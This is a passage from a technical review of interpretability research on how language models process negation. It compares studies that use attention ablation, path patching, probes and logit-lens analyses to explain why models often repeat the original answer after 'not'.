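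Negation also causes errors when the stakes are higher. Hasan and colleagues cite Elkins and Chun's 2026 audit of ethical decisions, in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation.

### Confidence and habit

Yoon and colleagues found that the six open models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it, as measured by the average log-probability of the tokens in the original answer. A person should show the opposite tendency, since someone who is sure that Madrid is the capital of Spain should find it easier to avoid naming Madrid. The strength and shape of the relationship varied between models. Yoon and colleagues explain that "not" does weaken the original answer, but often too little to overcome strong support for it. They report that further training on this problem reduces the repeats.

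Models also tend to give the same answer to different negated questions of the same type. Yoon and colleagues grouped questions by type, such as questions about capitals, and found each model's most frequent answer to the negated questions in each group. When that answer was also the original answer, models were less likely to change it. Gemma 3-12B changed its answer 34.2% of the time in such cases and 53.2% otherwise. The difference was in the same direction in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark. An additive score in which "not" favors Paris regardless of the country would produce the same pattern.

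Yoon and colleagues count repeats of the original answer when they identify a model's habitual answer, which is a weakness. Suppose a model repeats "white" unusually often because it is very confident about white objects. "White" could then become its most frequent answer under negation, even if the model never offers it as an alternative to "red" or "blue". The repeats would partly create the habit that is supposed to explain them. Counting only answers that differ from the original would avoid this. The models' activations do provide separate evidence for a habit, because negation favors similar candidates there even when the original answers differ.

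### Does "not" register?

A repeated answer could mean that the model failed to detect "not", or that it detected the word but still gave the original answer. Zhou and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities. They used GPT-4 to expand 81 handwritten pairs of prompts to 162, then put each pair into four templates, for a total of 648 pairs. The affirmative version of "An animal that is not an amphibian is" replaces "not" with "indeed", so both prompts have the same number of words. Each pair has one answer for the affirmative prompt, such as "frog", and one for the negated prompt, such as "dog".

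They tested six open models with roughly seven billion parameters each. All were base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training to follow instructions. Instead of letting the models write an answer, Zhou and colleagues compared the scores of the two candidates as the next token. Let g be the score of "dog" minus the score of "frog". For single tokens, this is the same gap in log-probability that patching experiments use. Then:

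- accuracy on affirmative prompts is the share of pairs with g(orig) < 0;
- accuracy on negated prompts is the share of pairs with g(neg) > 0;
- sensitivity is the share of pairs with g(neg) > g(orig).

Suppose g is −6 after "indeed" and −1 after "not". The model still ranks "frog" above "dog" on the negated prompt, so it gets that prompt wrong. But "not" moved g 5 points towards "dog", so the pair counts as sensitive.

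Accuracy was 91.8% to 96.5% on affirmative prompts and 45.2% to 57.6% on negated prompts. Sensitivity was 95.1% to 97.8%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models process negation internally but that something prevents the result from reaching the output.

High sensitivity alone is weak evidence for this. If "not" only made a model less certain and halved every gap, so that −6 became −3, the model would count as sensitive on every pair where it got the affirmative prompt right, even without representing what "not" excludes. Those pairs make up more than nine in ten.

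The accuracy figures rule out that simple version. A model that ignored "not", or only halved its gaps, would keep preferring "frog". Llama 3.1 got 95.2% of the affirmative prompts right, so if it behaved this way, it would get only 4.8% of the negated ones right. Its actual accuracy on the negated prompts was 50.5%, which is poor, but it means that the model's preference switched from the correct affirmative answer to the correct negated one in at least 45.7% of pairs.

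The models could still be guessing. If "not" wiped out the preference for "frog" and left the model choosing between the two words at random, accuracy would be about 50% and sensitivity would remain high. Zhou and colleagues replaced the two answers with random tokens, and in 500 repetitions the average shift was never as large as with the real answers. That shows the change concerns the relevant words, but a model that had merely lost its preference for "frog" would pass this check too. Averaging the scores of several answers for each prompt gives better evidence. Accuracy on negated prompts then rose to between 52.8% and 64.2%, and guessing wouldn't produce 64.2%.

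### Cutting off late attention

If the correct preference exists inside the model and something later overrides it, removing the later part should improve the answers. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a method they call Attention Sink. It forces attention heads into their default behavior, in these steps:

1. Choose a layer and run the model normally up to that point.
2. From that layer to the last, restrict every attention head so that a token can attend only to itself and the first token, which merely marks the start of the text. The heads can then no longer bring in information from the rest of the prompt.
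3. Leave the MLP layers running, so that they can continue to transform what has already reached the final position.
4. Compare the scores of the two answers.
5. Repeat with every other starting layer and report the one that gives the highest accuracy on negated prompts.

Accuracy on negated prompts improved in all six models:

| Model | Normal accuracy | Sensitivity | Best accuracy with late attention cut off | First layer cut, of total |
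|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma 2 | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo 2 | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |

Zhou and colleagues also applied the logit lens to intermediate layers, which skips all later computation, including the MLP layers. This helped less. Llama, for example, reached only 53.6%, so its later MLP layers apparently do something useful with the information already at the final position.

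They infer that some of the later attention heads are "shortcut heads", which detect "amphibian" in the prompt and promote associated words such as "frog", whether or not the prompt contains "not". Suppose that before late attention, g is −4 on the affirmative prompt and +1 on the negated one, so the model would get both right. If late attention then adds 2 points to "frog" in both prompts, g falls to −6 and −1, and the model answers "frog" both times.

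This example also explains why cutting off late attention did little harm to affirmative answers. In all six models, accuracy on affirmative prompts had nearly reached its normal level by the layer that worked best for negated ones. The late heads add support for "frog", which pushes the model toward the wrong answer on the negated prompt and isn't needed to get the right answer on the affirmative one.

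However, "shortcut" may be a misleading name, because the same contribution helps on an affirmative prompt, where it is just part of recalling a fact. The late heads may be ordinary recall heads whose output doesn't depend on "not", much as the component that promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan does so even when the question is about his country.

Zhou and colleagues looked for the origin of the bias by testing versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its training. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early on, then recovered and levelled off. Random guessing would keep accuracy near 50%, so a model well below that level must be systematically preferring the affirmative answer. OLMo 2 responded to "not" from an early stage of training, but the response was too small to change many answers.

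They suggest that the shortcut heads may have formed during the early drop. The timing fits, but the evidence is the model's scores, not ablations at each stage. A model that learned which animals are amphibians before it learned to handle "not" would produce the same curve, with or without specialised heads.

### How much do shortcut heads explain?

The reported gains are somewhat too large because Zhou and colleagues chose the starting layer by its accuracy on the same prompts they used to measure the improvement. With 28 to 42 layers to choose from, the highest accuracy will be partly due to luck. It would be fairer to choose the layer using half of the questions and measure accuracy on the other half.

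The gains of 17 points for Llama and 21 for Mistral are unlikely to be due to chance. If the four templates of each question tend to succeed or fail together, the dataset is equivalent to about 162 independent questions, and a single accuracy figure has a standard error of roughly 4 points. The gains of about 8 points for the two Qwen models are less certain. Averaging over several acceptable answers raised Qwen3's accuracy from 55.7% to 64.0% without ablation, which is almost the same improvement. Some of the failures on negated prompts may therefore come from accepting only "dog" as the correct animal.

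A second experiment supports the rough location of the interference in Llama. Zhou and colleagues restricted attention in a short window of layers, instead of cutting off all attention after a certain point. Accuracy on negated prompts rose when the window was around layer 17 and hardly changed when it was much later. The improvement is therefore less likely to come merely from removing a large part of the network. But each window still contains many heads, and the experiment doesn't identify which ones promote the wrong answer.

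Even with the best choice of layer, the models got 31% to 36% of the negated prompts wrong. Disabling late attention removed 18% to 38% of the errors, depending on the model. Late attention therefore can't explain all the errors, unless the method also destroys information that would have corrected other answers. That is possible, because it disables every late head at once.

The remaining errors could arise earlier, if "not" changes the preference in the right direction but not far enough. Yoon and colleagues favor this explanation for the instruction-tuned models they studied. It is compatible with shortcut heads, because a response to "not" that overcomes a small lead for "frog" may not overcome a larger one. Neither study measured both effects on the same prompts, so there is no good estimate yet of how many failures each causes.

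## How does the word "not" reach the prediction?

A transformer forms its answer at the last position of the prompt, usually several words after "not". In "What is not the capital of Spain?", an attention head at the last position could copy the negation directly from "not". Alternatively, one head could copy it to "capital", and a head in a later layer could copy it from there to the last position. The route matters because attention only runs backwards. The vector at "not" therefore contains nothing about the words after it, but the vector at "capital" can combine the negation with the thing negated.

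### From "not" to the negated phrase

Zhou and colleagues looked for the first step in Llama 3.1-8B, at the last token of the phrase that "not" applies to, such as "amphibian" in "An animal that is not an amphibian is". Their affirmative prompt differs only in having "indeed" in place of "not", so the vector for "amphibian" is the same in both prompts when it enters the first layer. Any later difference between the two vectors must come through attention, so a classifier that can tell them apart shows that attention has moved information there from earlier tokens.

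They trained and tested the classifier as follows:

1. Collect the residual stream at that token in every layer, for both prompts of each pair.
2. Set aside a tenth of the data for testing, and repeat the procedure ten times with a different tenth.
3. Reduce each remaining vector to two numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the axes along which the vectors vary most. PCA ignores which prompts contain "not".
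4. Find the direction in this plane that best separates the two groups, using linear discriminant analysis (LDA).
5. Keep the direction from whichever layer separates the training data best, project the vectors from all layers onto it, and fit a cut-off for each layer.
6. Measure accuracy on the test data, layer by layer.

LDA chooses the direction w that maximises

(w·(m_neg − m_aff))² / (wᵀSw),

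where m_neg and m_aff are the average vectors of the two groups and S describes the spread within each group. The fraction is large when the averages lie far apart along w and each group is tightly packed.

Accuracy rose through the first few layers and was nearly perfect by layer 4 of 32. The PCA step makes this result more informative than an ordinary probe would. Llama's vectors have 4,096 components, and a classifier with access to all of them might find an obscure combination that separates the groups. Here, two axes were enough to separate "not" from "indeed", even though the prompts also differ in topic, from animals and cities to operating systems, so the difference must be one of the larger ones in the data.

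The classifier may still be detecting only a difference between two words. An attention head that copies the preceding words into each token's vector would make "not" distinguishable from "indeed", just as it would "large" from "small". The classifier's result therefore doesn't show whether the vector for "amphibian" records a negated meaning or merely a nearby "not". The classifier could even be detecting "indeed", which is unusual in that position.

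Testing the same direction on "never" and "always" would help rule out the last possibility. A harder test would be whether the signal follows the grammatical scope of the negation. In "The man who does not own the car is my neighbor", it should appear at "own" but not at "neighbor". Even if a classifier passed both tests, researchers would still need to intervene on the signal to show that the model uses it.

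### Patching one path at a time

Yoon and colleagues intervened on the paths between particular groups of words in Gemma 3-12B. They divided each prompt into the negation, the category words ("the capital of"), the answer words ("Spain"), the last position, and everything else. In each layer, the contribution of a group G to the attention output at position t is

c(G→t) = Σₕ Wₕ Σₛ αₕ(t, s) vₕ(s),

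where h runs over the attention heads and s over the tokens in G. The weight αₕ(t, s) is how much attention head h pays from t to s, vₕ(s) is the vector it copies, and Wₕ maps the head's output into the residual stream. Because the attention output is a sum over source tokens, the researchers can replace one group's contribution and leave the rest alone:

o′(t) = o(t) − c(G→t) + c_paired(G→t).

Here c_paired comes from the other prompt in the pair. If the source is "not", the affirmative prompt has no matching token, so the edit deletes its contribution from the negated run.

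They patched in both directions, four layers at a time, and measured how much each edit undid the effect of "not" on the model's preference. The table gives the largest effect for each path, averaged over six benchmarks. Gemma 3-12B has 48 layers, numbered from 0.

| Path | Layers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "not" → category words | 8–11 | 15.1% |
| Category words → last position | 22–25 | 21.9% |
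| Other words → last position | 22–25 | 21.9% |
| Answer words → last position | 28–31 | 15.6% |
| "not" → last position | | 1.3% |

The negation seems to reach the category words first and the last position about 14 layers later. Direct copying from "not" to the last position has very little effect. The negation changes the activation there in a similar direction for many different questions, which is why researchers have tried to steer with that direction.

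The percentages come from separate experiments and aren't shares of a total. Yoon and colleagues also caution that the paths can interact, so the peaks don't establish a single sequence of steps. No experiment here follows the same signal from "not" to "capital" and on to the last position. One could check whether the category words relay the negation by cutting the path into them and then patching the path out of them. If they do relay it, the patch should have much less effect than it does without the cut.

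A patch from the category words to the last position also changes both how much the last position attends to those words and what their vectors contain. Only a change in the vectors would mean that the words carry the negation. The researchers separated the two changes for the answer words and found that the effect came mainly from the last position attending less to "Spain" when the question contains "not". They also found heads that attend more to the category words under negation. Some of the 21.9% may therefore reflect extra attention to information that is present even without "not".

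The other words matter as much as the category words. "What" and "is" come before "not" in the question about Spain, so they can't contain the negation. That leaves the question mark and any formatting that marks the end of the user's message, where the model may gather information about the whole question before answering.

In other prompts, the word order rules out the route through the category words. In the benchmark prompt "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", for example, "the occupation of" comes before the negation and can't receive information from it. The averages combine such prompts with ordinary questions. The direct path's average effect of 1.3% could come from an effect of about 8% in one benchmark and none in the other five.

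All these figures come from 1,540 pairs for which Gemma 3-12B had already replaced its original answer with a suitable one, so they describe the route when negation works. The researchers selected successful cases in the same way when they extended the experiment to Gemma 3-4B, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B. Many of Qwen's layers use linear attention, in which tokens write to a shared memory, so the researchers had to define the paths differently, and they warn against comparing the sizes of its effects with those in the other models.

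### Arrival at the last position

Zhou and colleagues examined the same stage in the base version of Llama 3.1-8B by editing what attention delivers to the last position. They used two methods, each applied to a few neighbouring layers at a time.

The first method was path patching. The researchers ran the model on the negated prompt but replaced the attention output at the last position, in layers 12 to 14 for example, with the output from the affirmative prompt. The MLP layers then recomputed their outputs. They counted how often the model's preference flipped from a correct answer, such as "dog", back to "frog". The second method was the attention cut-off from the previous section, limited to a short window of layers and to the last position.

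These experiments used several correct and several incorrect answers for each prompt and averaged the scores in each group. This raised Llama's ordinary accuracy on negated prompts to 54.6%, which left more correct answers to disrupt. It also made the results depend less on any one word.

Accuracy fell sharply when the window was around layer 14. Path patching also pointed to the middle layers, and both methods gave a similar result in Mistral-7B.

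Cutting off attention removes everything the last position would have collected, including the information that the prompt is about amphibians, so accuracy could fall because that information is missing. Patching mostly preserves the topic, since both prompts mention the same things, but it may add support for "frog" from the affirmative prompt. Neither problem affects both methods, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

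However, neither method shows which words the heads around layer 14 read from. Cutting off attention disconnects nearly all the earlier tokens together, and patching replaces the combined output. The probe found the negation at "amphibian" ten layers earlier, and the idea that these heads collect it from there is an inference from that result. The single-path patches in Gemma support that kind of route, but they come from a different model and different prompts.

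Both methods also hold the attention weights in all other layers at their values from the ordinary negated run, so later heads can't attend to different words in response to the edit. In Gemma, part of the effect of negation comes from the last position attending less to the answer words. If something similar happens in Llama, these experiments underestimate how much the layers around 14 contribute.

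### Is there a late switch?

A workshop study, *How Language Models Compute Negation*, compared factual prompts with and without negation in Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Its results suggest that the models alter recall while it is under way, rather than recalling Madrid as usual and then using a late component to detect the negation and reject the answer. Negation first became part of the information about the relation, meaning the kind of fact the prompt asks for. It reached the last position in the middle-to-late layers, and the model then paid less attention to the subject, such as "Spain".

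Yoon and colleagues found the same order of events. The two studies aren't entirely independent evidence, because both used Gemma 3 and pairs of factual prompts. Zhou and colleagues' results lend some support to this order. Accuracy on negated prompts improved when they cut off late attention, but it should have fallen if a late head had to read "not" from the prompt to reject the original answer. A late MLP layer could still act as a switch, using information that had already reached the last position.

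*How Language Models Compute Negation* attributes the fragility of negation to the number of stages that have to work together, and describes poor access to the signal as a less likely cause. The probe's near-perfect accuracy fits this explanation, but it shows only that a difference between "not" and "indeed" is available, and the later stages may need more information than that.

Earlier research on factual recall suggests why the relation words would be a useful place for negation to act. According to *Relation Before Entity* (2026), that research divides recall into three steps. The model builds up information about the subject at the subject's position, sends the relation to the last position, and then uses attention heads to extract the answer. Information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject. If negation travels with "the capital of", it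 arrives in time to affect how the model extracts an answer from "Spain", but it might arrive too late if it travelled with "Spain" instead. The peaks in Gemma have this order, at layers 22–25 for the category words and 28–31 for the answer words.

Some modifiers take a different route. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examines expressions that tie a fact to a particular time. Blocking attention from the subress words to the time expression harmed predictions when done in earlier layers, and blocking attention from the last position to the time expression harmed them when done in later layers. Blocking attention from the relation words had little effect, possibly because the subject and the time together already narrow down which relation the prompt is about. Models can therefore make good use of a direct path from a modifier to the last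 position, so the architecture doesn't force negation to go through other words.

### Evidence from GPT-2 Small

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, looked for the heads responsible for negation in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019. They built 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences from eight templates, covering such things as capitals, jobs, colors and abilities. For each pair they calculated a Negation Effect Score,

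NES = log P(t | a) − log P(t | n),

where a is the affirmative beginning of the sentence, n is the negated beginning, and t is the same target word in both cases.

The study classifies a positive score as a failure, which is hard to justify. If the target is "Paris" and the sentences begin "The capital of France is" and "The capital of France is not", a positive score means that "not" made "Paris" less likely, as it should. Every sentence in the template for capitals had a positive score, so the study reports a failure rate of 100%. The average score was 2.04, which means that negation typically made the target about 7.7 times less likely, if the logarithms are natural.

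To locate the effect, they replaced attention outputs at the last token of the negated beginning with those from the affirmative one, first by layer and then by head. The score changed most when they patched layers 4 to 6, particularly head 11 in layer 5 and head 4 in layer 4. They chose the heads using 938 pairs about abilities ("can jump" and "cannot jump") and tested them on 402 others to avoid picking heads that stood out by chance. Disabling the chosen heads raised the score for all five forms of negation they tested, including "can't" and "never", while disabling random heads had almost no effect.

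The formula Al Mofael and colleagues use implies that these heads work against negation, although they conclude that the heads are necessary for it. The researchers disabled the heads only in the negated run, so log P(t | a) stayed the same. The score can then rise only if the target becomes less likely after the negation, which means the heads must normally make it more likely, in spite of "not". A recall head whose output didn't depend on negation would behave this way. The researchers similarly suggest that, in their templates, the heads may mainly support affirmative statements, so removing them can help the model's prediction reflect the negation.

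More strangely, patching the chosen heads with activations from the affirmative run raised the average score for abilities even further than disabling the heads did. One would expect patching to lower the score from its unedited value of 0.96, because replacing every activation in the negated run with its affirmative counterpart would make the two predictions identical and the score 0. The researchers describe the change as a drift towards the affirmative, but by their own formula the target became less likely. The experiments show that the heads influence predictions in negated sentences, but don't establish that they carry out negation.

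On xNot360, an outside set of 360 sentence pairs, disabling the heads lowered the average score from 0.762 to 0.755, and inserting the affirmative activations brought it to 0.764. The first change is less than 1% and is in the opposite direction from the main result. These results are very weak evidence that the same circuit handles negation in ordinary text.

The design also provides little evidence about how negation reaches the prediction. Al Mofael and colleagues patched only the last token of each sentence beginning, so they couldn't detect negation passing through other words. If the beginning ends with "cannot" and the target is "jump", the negation signal starts at the position where the model makes its prediction.

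GPT-2 Small may be too limited to be a guide to larger models. In *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, Tariq, Cong and colleagues found that it scored close to chance on artificial tests of negation and relied mostly on which words were present. They then studied Gemma 2-27B, using made-up words so that the model couldn't use its knowledge of the world, and traced negation to a small set of features in layer 10.

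### Depth and word order

The layer numbers are easier to compare as shares of each model's depth. In Llama, the probe could detect "not" at the negated phrase about an eighth of the way through. In Gemma 3-12B, the effect on the category words peaked at about a fifth, and layer 10 of Gemma 2-27B is at a similar depth. The signal reached the last position around the middle in both Llama and Gemma 3-12B. The earlier depth in Llama is compatible with the Gemma results, because a probe detects when information becomes readable, while patching shows where replacing it has the largest effect. The GPT-2 heads are between a third and halfway through, but this is weak evidence given the doubts about what they do.

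The studies differ more in where the negation goes first. In Llama, Zhou and colleagues found it at "amphibian", the word that leads the model to the original answer, "frog". The closest equivalent in the question about Spain's capital is "Spain", but in Gemma the main route went through "the capital of", which specifies the kind of answer required.

Word order could account for this. In all four Llama templates, the word for the kind of answer comes before "not", as "animal" does in "An animal that is not an amphibian is", so it can't receive the negation. In the question about Spain, the category words come immediately after "not". Both sets of results would follow if negation attached to the next phrase, whatever that phrase contributed to the answer.

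Rearranged prompts could test this explanation. "Not an amphibian, this animal is a" puts "animal" after the negation, while "Of Spain, what is not the capital?" puts "Spain" before it. Patching single paths in both prompts would show whether the route depends on a word's role or on its distance from "not". It would be best to test both the base version of Llama 3.1-8B, which Zhou and colleagues studied, and the instruction-tuned version, which Yoon and colleagues studied.

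## Does the model suppress the negated answer or build an alternative?

Given the prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model could reach a suitable answer in two ways. In suppression, it would raise the scores of animals in general and then lower the scores of those the negation rules out, such as "frog" and "toad". In construction, it would first build a representation of "not an amphibian", which would then raise the scores of suitable animals such as "dog". Zhou and colleagues compare these accounts and take the main difference to be whether the model ever represents the negated phrase as a whole.

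The final scores can't show which account is right. A model converts the score z(t) of each token t into a probability with the softmax function,

P(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σₛ exp(z(s)).

Adding the same number to every score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Lowering the score of "frog" by 3 therefore has the same effect on the probabilities as raising every other token's score by 3. To tell whether the model suppresses "frog" or builds an alternative, researchers have to look at how it computes the scores.

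### Earlier evidence for each account

Some attention heads suppress tokens. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head that lowers the scores of the tokens it attends to. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, found similar suppression when models make lists. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to name three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, and kept the cases with three correct answers. They applied the logit lens to the output of each layer. From the middle layers on, the MLP layers raised the scores of all three answers, including any already given. From layer 28 of 32, attention lowered the scores of the answers already given, and the MLP layers strengthened this effect.

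Avoiding repetition resembles negation, since the model has to name a city other than Los Angeles. However, "Los Angeles" is already in the text, so a head can attend to it. "Madrid" doesn't appear in "What is not the capital of Spain?", nor does "frog" appear in the prompt about amphibians. A head that suppresses only the tokens it attends to could suppress "amphibian", but it would need some further step to suppress "frog".

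Research on MLP layers offers support for the idea that the model builds an alternative. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) split the output of these layers into contributions from single parameter vectors and found that each contribution promotes concepts, many of which people can interpret. If MLP layers work mostly by raising scores, it might be easier for a model to promote mammals than to demote amphibians. The finding is about prediction in general, though, and doesn't show what these layers do with "not".

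Zhou and colleagues also cite neuroscience in support of construction, but one of the experiments they cite seems to fit suppression better. In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024) measured the brain's magnetic fields while 26 people read phrases such as "really good" and "not good". They trained a classifier on affirmative phrases to tell adjectives like "bad" from adjectives like "good". The classifier could still tell them apart in negated phrases, at several points between 130 and 550 milliseconds after the adjective appeared. If the brain had represented "not good" as "bad", the classifier would have mistaken "good" for "bad" in that phrase. Its accuracy was lower after "not", but reliably so for only about 60 milliseconds. Zuanazzi and colleagues conclude that negation weakens the adjective's representation,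 and describe this as a possible suppression mechanism.

The recordings don't rule out that people construct a new meaning later. In a separate experiment, 78 people moved a mouse to rate a phrase's meaning on a scale such as "bad" to "good". After a negated adjective, they first moved towards the adjective's side and turned towards the opposite side only after about 700 milliseconds. By then the classifier could no longer distinguish the two kinds of adjective, so it couldn't have detected a new meaning. *"Not" in the brain and behavior* (Coopmans, Mai and Martin, 2024) adds that the response to "good" might stay similar after "not" simply because people are seeing the same word.

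### Reading words from the middle layers

Zhou and colleagues tested both accounts in Llama 3.1-8B, using the attention outputs that carry negation to the last position. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Run the model on each negated prompt and save the attention output at the last position in layers 10 to 18.
2. Apply the logit lens to each output, and list the ten tokens whose scores it raises most and the ten it lowers most.
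3. Ask another language model, gpt-oss-120b, which of the raised tokens relate to "not Y" and which of the lowered ones relate to Y.
4. Count the prompts with at least one such token in at least one layer.

Zhou and colleagues found evidence of construction in over 80% of prompts and of suppression in over 30%. In construction, the outputs raised "solid" when the prompt contained "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". In suppression, they lowered words related to the negated term, such as "Europeans", "european" and "europe" when that term was "Europe". Both kinds of evidence were most common at layer 14, where disabling attention also harmed negated answers the most. The pattern was similar in Mistral-7B. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both methods but rely more on construction.

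The count is lenient because one suitable token among 90 is enough. If the labeling model wrongly accepted each unrelated token with an independent probability of 2%, the chance of at least one false match would be 1 − 0.98⁹⁰, or about 84%. An error rate of 0.4% would produce false matches in about 30% of prompts. Zhou and colleagues did instruct the labeling model to leave out doubtful cases, and random errors wouldn't explain the peak at layer 14 unless that layer produces more readable words. But they don't report a control that would measure the error rate. They could have had the model label tokens from unrelated prompts, for example by looking for "not gas" in the outputs for "not in Asia".

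The definition of "not Y" is also broad, covering antonyms, anything logically incompatible with Y, and anything that strongly implies "not Y" given general knowledge. In a worked example in the instructions, "Remaining" counts as evidence for "not biodegradable", because something that remains hasn't decomposed. So associations much looser than "solid" for "not gas" can count as construction.

A more basic problem is that the model might promote many of these tokens even without negation. The word "animal" alone could lead it to promote "dog" and "mammal", which are both incompatible with "amphibian". Promoting "dog" should count as construction only if "dog" gets more support after "not an amphibian" than after "indeed an amphibian". The labeling experiment used only negated prompts, so it can't show whether "not" caused the promotion.

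The 80% and 30% aren't directly comparable either. Far more words are compatible with "not in Asia" than with "in Asia", which makes a match for construction easier to find. The bottom of a logit-lens list may also be harder to read than the top. Training rewards a model for giving likely words high scores, but lowering the score of an already very unlikely word makes almost no difference, so the lowest-scoring tokens could be more or less arbitrary. Zhou and colleagues found that the sparse features they examined in later MLP layers promoted readable words but demoted mostly uninterpretable ones. They take this as further evidence that construction is stronger, but it could also be a limitation of the lens.

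The lens would miss suppression if a head just reduced or stopped its support for an answer. If a head adds 4 to the score of "frog" in the affirmative prompt and 1 in the negated one, negation has removed 3 points, but "frog" still has a positive contribution and won't be among the lowest-scoring tokens. One would have to compare the head's contributions in the two prompts to see the loss.

### Three kinds of component

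Yoon and colleagues made this comparison in Gemma 3-12B. In the layers after the negation has reached the last position, they looked for attention heads and MLP neurons whose activity changes under negation. A neuron here is one of the numbers an MLP layer computes before combining them into its output.

They ranked heads by how much "not" changed their attention from the last position. For neurons, they also took the effect on the answer into account. If m is a neuron's activation and g is again the log-probability gap between the new answer and the original one, the neuron's score is

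S = (m_neg − m_orig) × ∂g/∂m.

The first factor is how much negation changes the neuron, and the second is how strongly a small change in the neuron would affect the model's preference. Their product estimates how much of the preference for the new answer depends on the neuron's response to "not". The effect was fairly concentrated, with the top 1% of 353,280 neurons accounting for 39.7% of the total positive score.

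To test the chosen components, Yoon and colleagues ran the model on negated prompts it had answered suitably, and replaced some activations with their values from the same prompts without "not". The table gives the average changes in log-probability (natural log). The last column shows what share of the effect of "not" on the model's preference each edit undid.

| Edit to the negated run | Original answer | New answer | Effect undone |
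|---|---|---|---|
| Restore what one head, L31H13, collects from the answer words | +0.13 | −0.03 | 0.8% |
| Restore five heads | +3.44 | −2.34 | 21.4% |
| Restore 256 neurons | +4.05 | −2.47 | 24.7% |
| Restore the five heads and the neurons | +4.94 | −4.55 | 35.2% |
| Double the effect of "not" on the neurons | −8.26 | −1.06 | −28.2% |

An increase of 3.44 makes the original answer about 31 times as likely. Restoring random components had much less effect, at 2.1% for five heads and 0.1% for 256 neurons. The chosen components clearly contribute, but together they account for only about a third of the effect.

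Yoon and colleagues divide the components into three kinds by what they do:

- Retrieval heads normally collect support for the original answer from the answer words, such as "Spain". Under negation, they attend less to these words.
- Category heads attend more to words such as "the capital of" and support many answers of the right kind. One of them, L26H3, promotes "color", "colour" and "pigment" in a question about a color.
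- Neurons in the MLP layers favor a particular answer within the category, such as "Paris". They tend to favor similar candidates whatever the original answer was.

The retrieval heads suppress the negated answer by not promoting it, while the neurons promote an alternative. On this account, the model might never build a representation that means "not the capital of Spain".

The evidence for the category heads is more mixed than this division suggests. In a sample of 36 examples, L25H8 supported the relevant candidates about as much without negation (average score 0.081) as with it (0.069). Removing this head made the original answer about four times as likely and the new answer about 40% less likely. If the head supported the whole category equally, removing it should make both answers less likely. It therefore seems to make the original answer less likely, either directly or through later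 layers. Another category head, L31H12, also supports several candidates while making the original answer less likely.

The neurons mostly suppress the original answer rather than promote an alternative. Doubling their response to "not" made the original answer thousands of times less likely, but the new answer also fell to about a third of its previous probability, so it gained only relative to the original. The highest-ranked neurons also differ between types of question. On average, only 21.5% of the top 256 for a given type were also in the overall top 256.

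Yoon and colleagues also tested whether these components carry the effect of "not" from the last position to the output. When they subtracted the average change that "not" makes at that position, Gemma 3-12B returned to its original answer in 56.6% of a set of factual questions. When they repeated this but kept the chosen heads and neurons at their negated values, it did so in only 17.4%, so the components carry a large part of the effect. Keeping them at those values reduced the number of returns in all four models examined, although the effects were smaller in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B.

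### Does the change depend on the excluded answer?

If a model excludes the original answer it knows, "not" should move the activations away from Madrid in the question about Spain and away from Paris in the one about France. If it falls back on a habitual answer, "not" should move the activations for both questions towards that same answer. Yoon and colleagues tested this with Distributed Alignment Search, a method that looks for a small set of directions that control a chosen property of the output.

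The method takes two prompts, x and x′, and replaces part of the activation for x with the corresponding part for x′:

h̃ = h(x) + UUᵀ(h(x′) − h(x)).

The columns of U are a few directions at right angles to each other, and UUᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along them. A training procedure adjusts these directions until the replacement changes the answer in the desired way. Yoon and colleagues used four directions at a time and learned two kinds of space from affirmative prompts:

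1. For a candidate space, x and x′ ask for the same kind of answer. Replacing this part of the activation for "What is the capital of Spain?" with the part from the question about France should change "Madrid" to "Paris".
2. For the category space, x and x′ ask for different kinds of answer. The replacement should lead the model to prefer, say, a religion to a city, without requiring any particular religion.

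The learned spaces worked much better than random ones. In Gemma 3-12B, replacing the candidate part moved the model's preference 32% to 38% of the way towards the other answer, depending on the category, compared with at most 0.2% for random spaces. Replacing the category part between two prompts of the same category moved the preference only 4.6% of the way, so the category space contains little information about the particular answer.

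Yoon and colleagues then kept the spaces fixed and measured how "not" changes activations within them. The category part stayed largely the same, but the candidate part changed, and it tended to move in a similar direction within each category even when the original answers differed. Moving activations in that direction favored the answer the model gives most often to negated questions of that type, which matches the habit already seen in the models' answers.

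However, a shared direction doesn't mean that the original answer has no influence. Suppose that a model gives the correct capital a score of 4 and other capitals 0, and that "not" takes 2 points from the original answer and adds 3 to Paris. In the question about Spain, Madrid falls to 2 and Paris rises to 3, so the model correctly answers "Paris". In the question about France, Paris loses 2 and gains 3, so it rises to 5 and the model wrongly answers "Paris" again. Written as changes to Madrid and Paris, the two effects are (−2, 3) and (0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.83, even though "not" takes points from a different original answer in each question. The 3 points added to Paris make the two effects similar and, in the question about France, outweigh the 2 points taken away.

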